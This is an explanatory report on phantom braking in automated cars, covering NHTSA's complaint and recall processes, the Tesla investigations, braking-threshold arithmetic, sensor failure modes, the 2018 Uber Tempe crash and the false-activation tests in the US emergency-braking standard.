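# Phantom Braking Complaints and Unspecified Preferences in Automated Driving

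## What phantom braking is and how American regulators look into it

Phantom braking is braking, or marked slowing, by a car's automated system when the driver can see no hazard to justify it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collected many reports of it in Tesla cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page summary with which its Office of Defects Investigation closed the case, describes a typical event. The car is traveling at highway speed on a clear road, often in sunshine with shadows across the lanes, and the driver has switched on a system that holds the car's speed. With no vehicle ahead in the lane, the car loses 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and the driver presses the accelerator to override the braking and recover speed. The car stays in its lane and does not stop.

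Those figures cover a wide range of braking. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is a deceleration of about 1.5 metres per second squared, roughly that of a driver slowing for a distant red light. The deceleration is nearly 9 metres per second squared when a car loses 20 mph in one second, which is close to the limit of tyres on dry tarmac. Owners often used the phrase "phantom braking", according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened the same case. They said the braking came without warning, at random, and often several times in a single drive.

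### Three events under one name

Phantom braking covers several kinds of events that feel quite different to the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the alleged defect as Autopilot, Tesla's package of driving aids, braking when there is no imminent collision hazard. NHTSA divided the allegations into three groups. In a false collision warning, the car alerts the driver to a crash that is not coming, and may not change speed. Unnecessary emergency braking is a hard stop, or the start of one, by the collision-prevention system. Excessive or unrequested braking covers the remaining cases, in which the car slows more than the traffic calls for or, as in the typical report, slows when nothing calls for it.

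NHTSA's description of the alleged defect narrowed over time. In its first letter to Tesla on the subject, NHTSA (2022) named five symptoms, including outright failure of the car's collision equipment and emergency braking that did not happen when it should have. Braking that fails to happen is the reverse of phantom braking. It is a missed hazard, where the danger is real and the system acts too late or not at all. By 2024 the agency had dropped both symptoms. When it closed the case in 2026, it described the alleged defect more narrowly still, as slowing that occurs only while the driver has the cruise or Autopilot functions switched on. Any count of phantom-braking reports therefore depends on which description the person counting used.

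Drivers and engineers also judge these events differently. Engineers call an intervention a false activation when no hazard exists, whereas drivers complain of phantom braking when they see no hazard. Usually both descriptions fit the same event, but a car could slow for something real that the driver has not noticed, and the driver might well file the same complaint.

### Emergency braking, cruise control and driver assistance

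Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road at all times and brakes hard when it predicts an imminent collision. The definition in the federal standard, reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), covers collisions with vehicles, objects and road users in or near the car's path. Adaptive cruise control is a convenience feature that the driver switches on and sets to a chosen speed and gap. The system then controls the engine and brakes to hold that speed on an open road and keep that gap behind any vehicle ahead.

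Both are forms of driver assistance, meaning automation that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver stays fully responsible. NHTSA sorts such systems into levels. Emergency interventions are Level 0 because they last only a moment. Level 1 systems give continuous help with either speed or steering, as adaptive cruise control does when it works alone. Level 2 systems, such as Autopilot, give continuous help with both at once.

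It matters a great deal to the driver which system braked. A driver who distrusts cruise control can leave it off, though that means losing a feature that came with the car. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) stays active whether or not the driver has turned on any assistance. The two systems also have different purposes. AEB is meant to brake hard in an emergency, so judging a complaint about it depends on whether the emergency was real. Cruise control is meant to hold a steady speed, so an unexplained loss of 15 mph means it failed to do what the driver switched it on to do.

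It is hard to tell after the event which system braked the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted that automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the Tesla cars under investigation sounds and displays a collision warning when it intervenes. But a startled driver may not notice which system acted. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to state, for each reported incident, whether AEB had activated, the car's speed before and after, how sharply it slowed, and what target the system had detected.

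### What a car is supposed to do

Whether needless slowing counts as a fault depends on what the car was supposed to do. For example, a taxi passenger might ask to reach the station by nine and to stay within the speed limit. Those instructions are a specification. Checking them with a clock and a speedometer gives a clear pass or fail, and a check of this kind is a metric. The passenger also expects the driver not to brake hard on an empty road, but doesn't say so because it seems obvious. This is a tacit expectation. A driver who arrives at five to nine without speeding, but brakes hard four times for no reason, has followed every instruction, yet the passenger will probably not hire that driver again.

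An automated car's specification consists of the written requirements that engineers work from and any cost function or training objective. A cost function is a formula that scores possible manoeuvres so that the software can pick the one with the lowest score. A training objective is the score that developers train a learned system to improve. An unspecified preference is something that users want from the car's behaviour but that no part of the specification states.

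A formal safety metric is a defined measurement with a pass mark or a score, such as a crash rate or a track test. The federal AEB standard contains several, requiring cars to avoid hitting vehicles ahead and pedestrians in a set of test scenarios at increasing speeds, and to activate AEB at speeds up to 90 mph. According to NHTSA's press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, almost all new light vehicles already have some form of AEB, but 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. NHTSA therefore proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. It also asked the public for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

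### How trouble comes to NHTSA's attention

NHTSA learns much of what it knows about cars on the road from their drivers. Anyone can file an owner complaint online or by telephone, even if they do not own the car, and the agency records it in a standard form called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire (VOQ). NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports more than 6,000 complaints a month. In 2019 the agency received 75,267, of which 32,482 needed further substantive review. Each complaint includes a narrative in the driver's own words, and staff assigned to each manufacturer read new complaints about its vehicles daily.

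Manufacturers supply a second stream of data, known as early warning reports. Every quarter they may have to submit production totals, claims of death or injury, warranty and property damage claims, consumer complaints, and field reports, in which dealers or company staff describe a malfunction. NHTSA receives the complaints and warranty claims as totals, coded by the component or system at issue. A complaint made only to the carmaker may therefore add one to the total under a component code, with no mention of the empty road or the shadows. NHTSA can ask for the details behind a total, but only after someone there has noticed it.

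Since 2021, NHTSA has also required named manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automation. The agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rules are stricter for cars that drive themselves without a human driver's involvement. Manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn of, and some cars record and transmit much less data than others, so the agency warns against treating the totals as representative.

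NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order treats a car as involved in a crash if its braking allegedly contributed to another vehicle's impact, even if nothing touched the car itself. If a following driver swerves to avoid a suddenly slowing car and hits a barrier, the order could therefore cover the event, provided that the harm was serious enough. But the order doesn't cover events without a physical impact. In the same notice, NHTSA declined to widen the order and observed that requiring reports of near-misses would add to the industry's burden. For events below the reporting thresholds, it relies on other sources, such as owner complaints and media reports.

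Phantom braking typically involves no collision, so the crash order does not cover it, and the quarterly reports may include it only as part of a total. The regulator therefore gets full descriptions mainly from owner complaints, which depend on drivers being annoyed or frightened enough to write them.

### From screening to recall

The Office of Defects Investigation first removes reports that have nothing to do with vehicle safety, for which NHTSA gives the example of complaints about the quality of seat upholstery. Staff look for patterns in what remains, and then an investigator rates each potential problem on a grid of severity against frequency. Severity combines the worst injury to be expected with how readily a typical driver would notice the condition, for instance through a warning light or an odd noise. Frequency is a rate, based on the number of incidents in a defined period.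 The office uses different grids for different hazards. Its generic example looks like this, with frequency rising from 1 to 5:

| Consequence of failure | Can a driver detect the condition? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal injury | Poorly or not at all | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Moderate injury | Poorly or not at all | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
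| Severe or fatal injury | Reasonably well | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate injury | Reasonably well | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Minor injury | Not considered | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Phantom braking is hard to place on such a grid. Owners say it comes without warning, and a hard stop in fast traffic could cause a serious rear-end collision. Both are reasons to put it in a high row. But if the reports mention no injuries, an investigator may reasonably put it in the bottom row, where even the most frequent problem rates no higher than yellow and ranks below a rare but dangerous one.

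No set number of complaints opens an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If the evidence seems sufficient, the office opens a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish within eight months. It asks the manufacturer for production figures, complaints, technical documents and the company's view of the problem. The Tesla case stayed at this stage for more than four years and ended without a recall. If investigators need further tests or analysis, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which they aim to finish within 18 months. They may then use the agency's test centre or ask other carmakers for comparable data.

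Few cases end with a recall order. If the evidence points to a safety defect and the manufacturer has not acted, NHTSA can formally request a recall, and as a last resort it can make its own finding and order one. More often the manufacturer files a recall report while it is still talking with the agency, which NHTSA calls an influenced recall. Many problems never reach a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA processed 966 recalls and opened only 37 new investigations. A manufacturer must also report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it, and must then notify owners and offer a free remedy.

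### What makes a defect a safety defect

All of these steps lead to one legal test. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a defect includes any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material". Because the definition includes performance, a car can have a software defect even if no part is broken. The defect must also relate to motor vehicle safety, which the statute describes as protection of the public against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident happens. A risk can be unreasonable before anyone has crashed. The statute sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so courts have had to interpret the term.

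A car can meet every federal safety standard and still have a safety defect. The U.S. Code defines these standards as minimums, and it provides that complying with them does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue.

The phantom-braking complaints also raise the possibility that a car could satisfy every stated safety requirement and still behave in a way its users reject. It might meet the standards, perform well in the tests and pose no risk that a regulator would call unreasonable, while its owners switch off the cruise control because they cannot stand the way the car brakes.

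## How a car decides to brake, and why it brakes for nothing

An automated car's software runs a chain of calculations many times a second to determine whether to brake, and an error anywhere in the chain can slow the car on an empty road. Carmakers publish little about the software in the cars they sell. One of the fuller public descriptions comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The test car had more sensors than ordinary cars do, but its software went through much the same stages.

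### From sensor reading to brake command

A car's decision to brake starts with measurements from its sensors. Uber's car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit on the roof. Radar emits radio waves, lidar emits laser light, and both measure the distance to an object by timing the reflection. The lidar reached a little over 100 metres and the radars up to 180. Software merged all the measurements into a list of objects around the car.

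It then linked each object to earlier detections of the same object, forming a track. Changes in position along the track give the object's speed and heading. The software also classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

The software then used the classification to predict where the object would go. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, it assumed movement along that lane and combined this assumption with the vehicle's track. For an "other" object, it assumed no movement. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the track and started the prediction again.

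Finally, the software compared the predicted paths with the car's own planned path. Where they crossed, it adjusted the car's speed or steering, usually gently. It treated a situation as an emergency only if avoiding a collision would take very hard or very abrupt braking.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in an ordinary car typically uses a shorter version of this chain. The software picks out the nearest object in the car's path, estimates the time until the car will reach it, and brakes if that time falls below a set limit.

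### Measuring urgency

Engineers commonly use two measures of urgency. Time to collision is the time left before impact if speeds stay constant. It equals the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Required deceleration is the minimum constant braking needed to avoid hitting the object. For a stationary object, it equals v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is the distance. For a slower vehicle ahead moving at constant speed, v is the difference between the two speeds.

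Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, when a stationary object appears 60 metres ahead. The time to collision is two seconds. The required deceleration is 30²/(2 × 60), or 7.5 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking but possible with good tyres on a dry road.

If the software waits half a second for better evidence, the car covers another 15 metres and the required deceleration rises to 10 m/s², which is more than a dry road usually allows. Police determined that Uber's car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on the dry street where it crashed. A car that starts braking at that rate 45 metres from the object will still hit it at about 21 mph.

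Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so the same time to collision requires harder braking at higher speed. With 1.2 seconds left, a car closing at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 4.2 m/s². At 30 metres per second it needs 12.5 m/s², more than any ordinary car can achieve. A system that waits until 1.2 seconds before impact can therefore prevent many collisions in town, but on a highway it can only reduce the severity of an impact with a stopped vehicle. To prevent highway collisions, engineers have to let the car brake sooner, when the object is further away and the evidence for it is weaker.

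### How much evidence should be enough?

The software never has certainty, so engineers must decide how likely a hazard has to be before the car brakes. Call that likelihood p. Let C_miss be the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the braking is needless only when the hazard is not real. If it does not brake, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

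p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake once the probability of a real hazard reaches 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A car that brakes at this threshold will be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. Braking is more often justified when the probability is well above the threshold, so the overall share of false interventions depends on the mix of clear and doubtful hazards the car meets. But most borderline interventions will be false even if the engineers have made no mistake and the software works as intended.

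This simple version assumes that braking prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold roughly doubles to 0.2%. It also assumes that the car must decide now, when in practice the software can check again a tenth of a second later. Waiting adds little risk while the object is far away, but in the example above it becomes very dangerous within half a second. A well-designed system should therefore require stronger evidence at long range and accept weaker evidence as time runs out.

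The decision to brake depends heavily on what engineers include in C_false. A needless stop can cause a rear-end crash, and some evidence suggests that automated cars are prone to these crashes. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These counts do not separate needless braking from ordinary stops, so they show only that such cars were often hit from behind.

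A needless stop also frightens people, and may lead a driver to switch off a feature that would have helped later. If engineers count only crashes, they will set C_false lower than the driver would, and the car will brake more often than the driver wants. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, rather than 1,000 times, would set the threshold at about 1% instead of 0.1%.

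The frequency of phantom braking also depends on how many decisions the system makes, so an error rate that looks tiny in the laboratory can still be very noticeable to an owner. A system that assesses the road ten times a second makes 36,000 assessments an hour. If one in a million wrongly triggered the brakes, and the errors were independent, the car would brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving, or roughly once a month for someone who drives an hour a day.

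### What the sensors and maps get wrong

Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but it measures direction much less precisely, and many automotive radars can barely measure height. At 100 metres, an error of two degrees puts an object 3.5 metres from its true position. That is enough to make a roadside sign appear to be in the lane, or an overhead bridge appear to be on the road surface. Closing speed can't distinguish either one from a stalled truck, because all three are stationary.

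A common filter discounts echoes from objects that the radar has never measured as moving. This removes the echoes from most bridges but also from some stopped vehicles, which is one reason owner's manuals often warn that adaptive cruise control may not brake for a stationary car. Another filter makes the car wait to brake until a camera confirms the object.

Cameras, by contrast, give direction precisely, but a single image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from cues such as an object's apparent size and where it seems to touch the road. The sharp edge of a shadow can resemble the edge of something solid, which would fit the Tesla complaints about sunny roads. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), some of the behaviour in Tesla's data also matched the company's mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both observations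 point towards the cameras, though NHTSA did not publish a technical diagnosis.

Small errors in a camera image can also produce large errors in time to collision. Software can estimate that time from how quickly an object grows in the image. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the image of a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead grows by about 5% in a tenth of a second. If the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed as the car, the gap isn't closing, but software that draws the vehicle's outline 5% too large in one frame will still calculate a time to collision of about two seconds. Averaging over several frames removes most of these errors, but it also delays the response to a real hazard.

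When a car has more than one sensor, engineers have to decide what it should do if the sensors disagree. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 1% of hazards and each give a false alarm in 0.1% of safe situations, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a hazard, it misses only 0.01% of hazards, but false alarms double to 0.2%. If it brakes only when both detect one, false alarms fall to one in a million safe situations, but the car misses about 2% of hazards.

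Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar on similar grounds. The news site Electrek published messages in which he wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" but conceded that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone (*NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*). His argument is strongest against a system that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle. It is weaker against software that weighs each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions, since radar that is a nuisance in sunshine may be very valuable in fog.

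Some needless slowing comes from a wrong speed limit rather than from object detection. A car that adjusts its cruising speed to the legal limit may rely on a stored map, which may be out of date or may place the car on a slower road beside the highway. A drop from 65 to 45 mph then looks to the driver like phantom braking, although the collision software has detected nothing. Filters for false objects cannot fix this, but engineers can program the car to check the map against speed signs its camera has read, slow more gradually, or ask the driver to confirm the new limit.

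Predictions can be wrong even when the sensors are right. When the road bends, a parked car may be straight ahead without being in the moving car's path. A truck that drifts towards the line in the next lane may look as if it is about to cut in. A driver who can see the curve, or who has watched the truck wobble for the last mile, sees no hazard.

### Three ways to build the decision

The simplest design is a threshold rule, such as braking when time to collision falls below a fixed number of seconds. Engineers can inspect it, test it and explain afterwards why the car braked. But a basic rule doesn't use earlier estimates, and it treats a doubtful detection the same as a confident one. If an estimate fluctuates around the threshold, the car may brake, release and brake again.

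A planner instead uses a cost function to choose among many possible manoeuvres. The function usually adds up penalties for collision risk, delay, leaving the lane and abrupt movement. The sizes of these penalties play the same role as C_miss and C_false above, but a planner can also choose to brake partially.

Take a planner that counts a missed hazard as 1,000. Hard braking costs 1 and removes the danger, while gentle slowing costs 0.1 and halves the expected loss. The totals are then:

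| Probability that the hazard is real | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 | Keep speed |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | Slow gently |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 2.60 | 1.00 | Brake hard |

In the middle row, the planner slows the car although the hazard is absent 1,999 times out of 2,000. This resembles the typical Tesla complaint, in which the car loses some speed without stopping. It does not establish that Tesla's software works this way, because other designs could produce the same behaviour, but it suggests why a planner might slow needlessly more often than it brakes hard. The cost function penalises gentle slowing only lightly, so very little evidence of a hazard is enough to trigger it. If the function has no added penalty for slowing repeatedly on a clear road, the planner will slow each time it has that little evidence.

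The third design is a neural network trained to imitate human driving. Engineers record camera footage and the driver's actions, then adjust the network until its outputs resemble those actions. No one has to write a braking threshold, but the network may pick up cues that merely accompany braking. For example, drivers often slow near highway bridges because traffic joins at the junctions there. A network could reduce its training error by associating bridges with slowing, and would then slow the car under a bridge on an empty road.

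The usual way of scoring such a network can also hide the problem. Suppose engineers measure the average squared difference between the network's deceleration and a human driver's. Over ten hours of otherwise perfect driving, one needless slowing of 3 m/s² for two seconds adds as much to the score as a constant error of about 0.02 m/s², which no passenger would feel. But many would complain about the sudden slowing. Engineers can correct for this by adding more recordings of empty roads with bridges and shadows, or by giving extra weight to errors where the network brakes and the human driver did not.

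Real cars can combine these designs. Uber's test car planned its ordinary movements continuously but applied fixed limits in emergencies, and a carmaker can run a simple AEB rule alongside a learned driving system. Fixing one system may therefore leave another cause of phantom braking in place.

### How briefly a false object can trigger the brakes

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested a threshold rule in a driving simulator, using a car with lidar whose AEB was set to brake when time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. They first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each with normal detections. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of these runs, always for a real hazard.

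They then inserted false objects into the list of detections. In highway scenarios, the car made a needless emergency stop in 41.8% of runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the false object lasted less than 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than most drivers' reaction time. A driver watching the road would probably not have known why the car braked. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards, which leaves little room to avoid a rear-end crash.

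The researchers created the false objects themselves, so the 41.8% doesn't estimate how often real cars do this. Some of the baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. Time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in the normal runs, yet emergency braking set to trigger at 1.2 seconds still occurred. The finding about duration is more persuasive, since a rule that uses only the latest estimate can respond to an object that appears for a single frame.

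The obvious remedy is to let the car brake hard only for objects that persist across several frames. When Ganiuly and colleagues required three consecutive frames, false emergency braking fell by 63.7%. The drop would have been far greater if errors in each frame were independent, because a detector that gives a false alarm in 1% of frames would then give three in a row only once in a million. But the causes of false alarms, such as bridges and shadows, stay in place from one frame to the next, so the errors tend to repeat.

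At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first. In the earlier highway example, the car travels six metres during that delay, and the required deceleration rises from 7.5 to 8.3 m/s². The car can still brake that hard on a dry road, with a small margin, but not on a wet one.

Brief gaps in detection are even more dangerous than brief false objects. In the same study, the researchers made the vehicle ahead disappear from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds. The software treated it as a new object when it reappeared, and the car crashed in 27.3% of highway-following runs. Slowing the car whenever the detections became unstable cut this to 9.4% but raised average travel time by 6.8%. From the driver's point of view, this safeguard also causes phantom braking, because the car slows when its detections are unreliable, even if the road is clear.

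### The pause in Uber's test car

The Tempe crash exposed the danger of how Uber's engineers had tried to prevent needless emergency braking. Their software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

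If the danger remained after one second and the car could still avoid a collision without exceeding its braking limits, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If it could no longer avoid a collision, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed the car to brake at the maximum just to reduce the force of an impact. The limits made it very difficult to avoid a collision at the last moment, since braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second and so took 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

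On the night of the crash, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk as the car approached at about 44 mph. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Over the next four seconds, it switched its classification of her several times among vehicle, "other" and bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane.

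The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By the formula above, stopping in time required braking at a little over 8 m/s², more than Uber's limit but less than the 9 m/s² the road could support. The one-second pause then began, and when it ended, 0.2 seconds remained and the car was still travelling at about 40 mph. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

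The software had already failed before the pause, spending more than four seconds without predicting the woman's path. The two failures are probably connected. A system with such unstable classifications would brake for nothing very often unless something held it back, and Uber chose to hold back the brakes while it was still improving the perception. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected that the pause, together with a design that did not brake for an unavoidable crash, removed layers of protection.

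Uber's design also depended heavily on the operator. Suppose an attentive person would catch 99 of every 100 hazards that the software ignores. The expected harm from a miss would then fall by a factor of 100, and the braking threshold in the earlier example would rise from 0.1% to about 9%, so the car should brake much less often. If nobody is watching, the threshold should stay near 0.1%. Uber's operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down at the console, and the NTSB observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures.

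Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own AEB that might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

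After the crash, Uber gradually removed the pause and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changes, and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on during automated driving.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is now investigating Tesla cars for missing hazards while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software sometimes fails to detect the problem, or warns too late for the driver to react.

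NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Limits in Tesla's data may have led to an undercount.

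In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency is examining whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert drivers early enough for them to respond.

These crashes may be connected to the complaints about phantom braking. In glare or fog, a real vehicle may leave only a faint trace in the camera image. If Tesla had made its software ignore more faint traces to reduce needless braking, the cars might also have missed more real vehicles. NHTSA is asking about this possibility. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla to list changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and to describe any trade-off for each change, including changes in the rate of missed detections.

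No published source so far links the crashes to Tesla's efforts to reduce phantom braking. NHTSA raised the question in its request but did not make a finding. A simpler explanation is that glare or dust may leave the cameras with too little information to detect a vehicle at any threshold. In that case, the software would have missed the vehicle even if Tesla had never tried to reduce needless braking.

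Tesla's data could help separate these explanations. If an update reduced false braking only by raising the threshold, missed hazards should have increased. If it made the software better at distinguishing real vehicles from glare, both kinds of error could have fallen. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the counts needed to check this for each update. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for Tesla's complete answer to September 23, 2026, because Tesla said it needed more time to compile the supporting studies.

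## What safety tests say about needless braking

Safety tests influence which braking errors engineers work hardest to avoid. Most tests put an obstacle in front of a car and check whether it stops in time, so a car that misses hazards will fail. Few check whether a car keeps going when its path is clear, and none of the main ones limits how often it may brake needlessly in ordinary driving.

### When the US standard requires a car to stop

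NHTSA issued the US standard for AEB, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, in May 2024. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, requires AEB to work at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians. The car must also pass track tests at lower speeds without touching the target. In some of these tests, a machine presses the brake pedal about one second after the collision warning, imitating a driver who brakes too lightly, and AEB has to supply the rest of the braking.

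| Target | Top test speed, AEB alone | Top test speed, driver also braking | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 50 mph | 62 mph | Day |
| Car moving at 12 mph | 50 mph | 62 mph | Day |
| Car ahead that starts to brake | 50 mph | 50 mph | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 37 mph | Not tested | Day and dark |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 31 mph | Not tested | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 34 mph | Not tested | Day and dark |
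| Adult walking along the road | 40 mph | Not tested | Day and dark |

These speeds matter for phantom braking because a faster car has to start braking earlier to avoid a collision. With braking of 9 m/s², a car traveling at 50 mph must start at least 1.2 seconds before it would reach a stationary target, compared with about 0.6 seconds at 25 mph. Carmakers agreed in 2016 to fit AEB voluntarily, but that commitment covered speeds only up to 25 mph. NHTSA estimates that the new standard will save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries.

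### A steel plate and two parked cars

The standard contains two tests for false activations, both at 50 mph in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, and it can produce a strong radar echo though it is safe to drive over. In the other, the car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. The car passes each test if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) to any braking by the driver.

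Consumer Reports, a non-profit group that tests products, wanted NHTSA to allow no needless braking, arguing that passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and could be confused or distracted by it. NHTSA kept the 0.25 g limit. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which explains the final rule, the agency said that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

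The 0.25 g limit is generous, though measurement error could justify some tolerance. A car that slows at 0.24 g loses about 16 mph in three seconds, so the milder braking that Tesla owners described would pass even if it happened on the steel plate. NHTSA based its limit on crash risk, whereas Consumer Reports asked about what people in the car would feel.

The test conditions also exclude several likely causes of phantom braking. During a test, the car must not drive under a bridge or overhead sign, and nothing else may stand within 7.4 metres of its path. Testers do not drive in rain or fog, or towards or away from a low sun. These conditions make results repeatable, which a legal standard needs, but a car that brakes for every highway bridge could still pass the tests.

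A handful of runs also can't reliably reveal a rare error. A car that brakes hard for one steel plate in a hundred would pass ten runs in a row about 90% of the time.

NHTSA describes the two tests as a minimum that cannot rule out false activations. The Automotive Safety Council, a group of parts suppliers, objected that a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular test. Other industry groups said that two scenarios are a poor guide to behaviour on real roads. Both points are fair, but as NHTSA replied, they are better reasons to add tests than to have none, and the industry groups had not proposed any.

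NHTSA also considered requiring cars to record any AEB event that cut speed by more than 12 mph. Such records could have shown how often hard interventions happen outside a test track. Volkswagen objected that judging whether an intervention was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current vehicles could not store. Mitsubishi pointed out that nobody had clearly defined a false activation. NHTSA did not adopt the recording requirement.

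### Would the standard cause more needless braking?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. Toyota argued that AEB would have to act so early at high speeds that it could not allow for what the driver ahead intended to do. Volkswagen said that pedestrians often change course to avoid a collision, so early braking would sometimes be needless. The Alliance submitted a simulation of a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction, in which the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. It said that a human driver following behind could not react that quickly and would probably hit the car.

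NHTSA called these claims largely speculative in its reply to the petitions, published in November 2024 under the same title as the rule. The petitioners had provided no data on how much false braking would increase, and NHTSA knew of none. In its cost-benefit analysis, the agency had assumed that false activations would be as frequent under the standard as in existing cars, so it added no costs for them. It conceded that the estimated benefits would shrink without this assumption. But it put the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, and considered it unlikely that extra rear-end crashes would make the costs exceed the benefits.

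That margin makes NHTSA's case on crashes fairly strong. The assumption behind it is weaker, because earlier braking causes more false activations unless the sensors or software improve. NHTSA noted that one car it tested could already meet the requirements and cost less than the market average, but it had no figures for how often such a car brakes needlessly on real roads. Its analysis also didn't count the annoyance of a needless stop that ends without a crash.

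Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph. This would have done little to reduce false braking, because it would barely have delayed the decision to brake. A car braking at 9 m/s² sheds its last 6 mph in about 40 centimetres, whatever its original speed, and at 50 mph it covers that distance in 0.02 seconds. NHTSA estimated that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious injuries and one more death among pedestrians each year.

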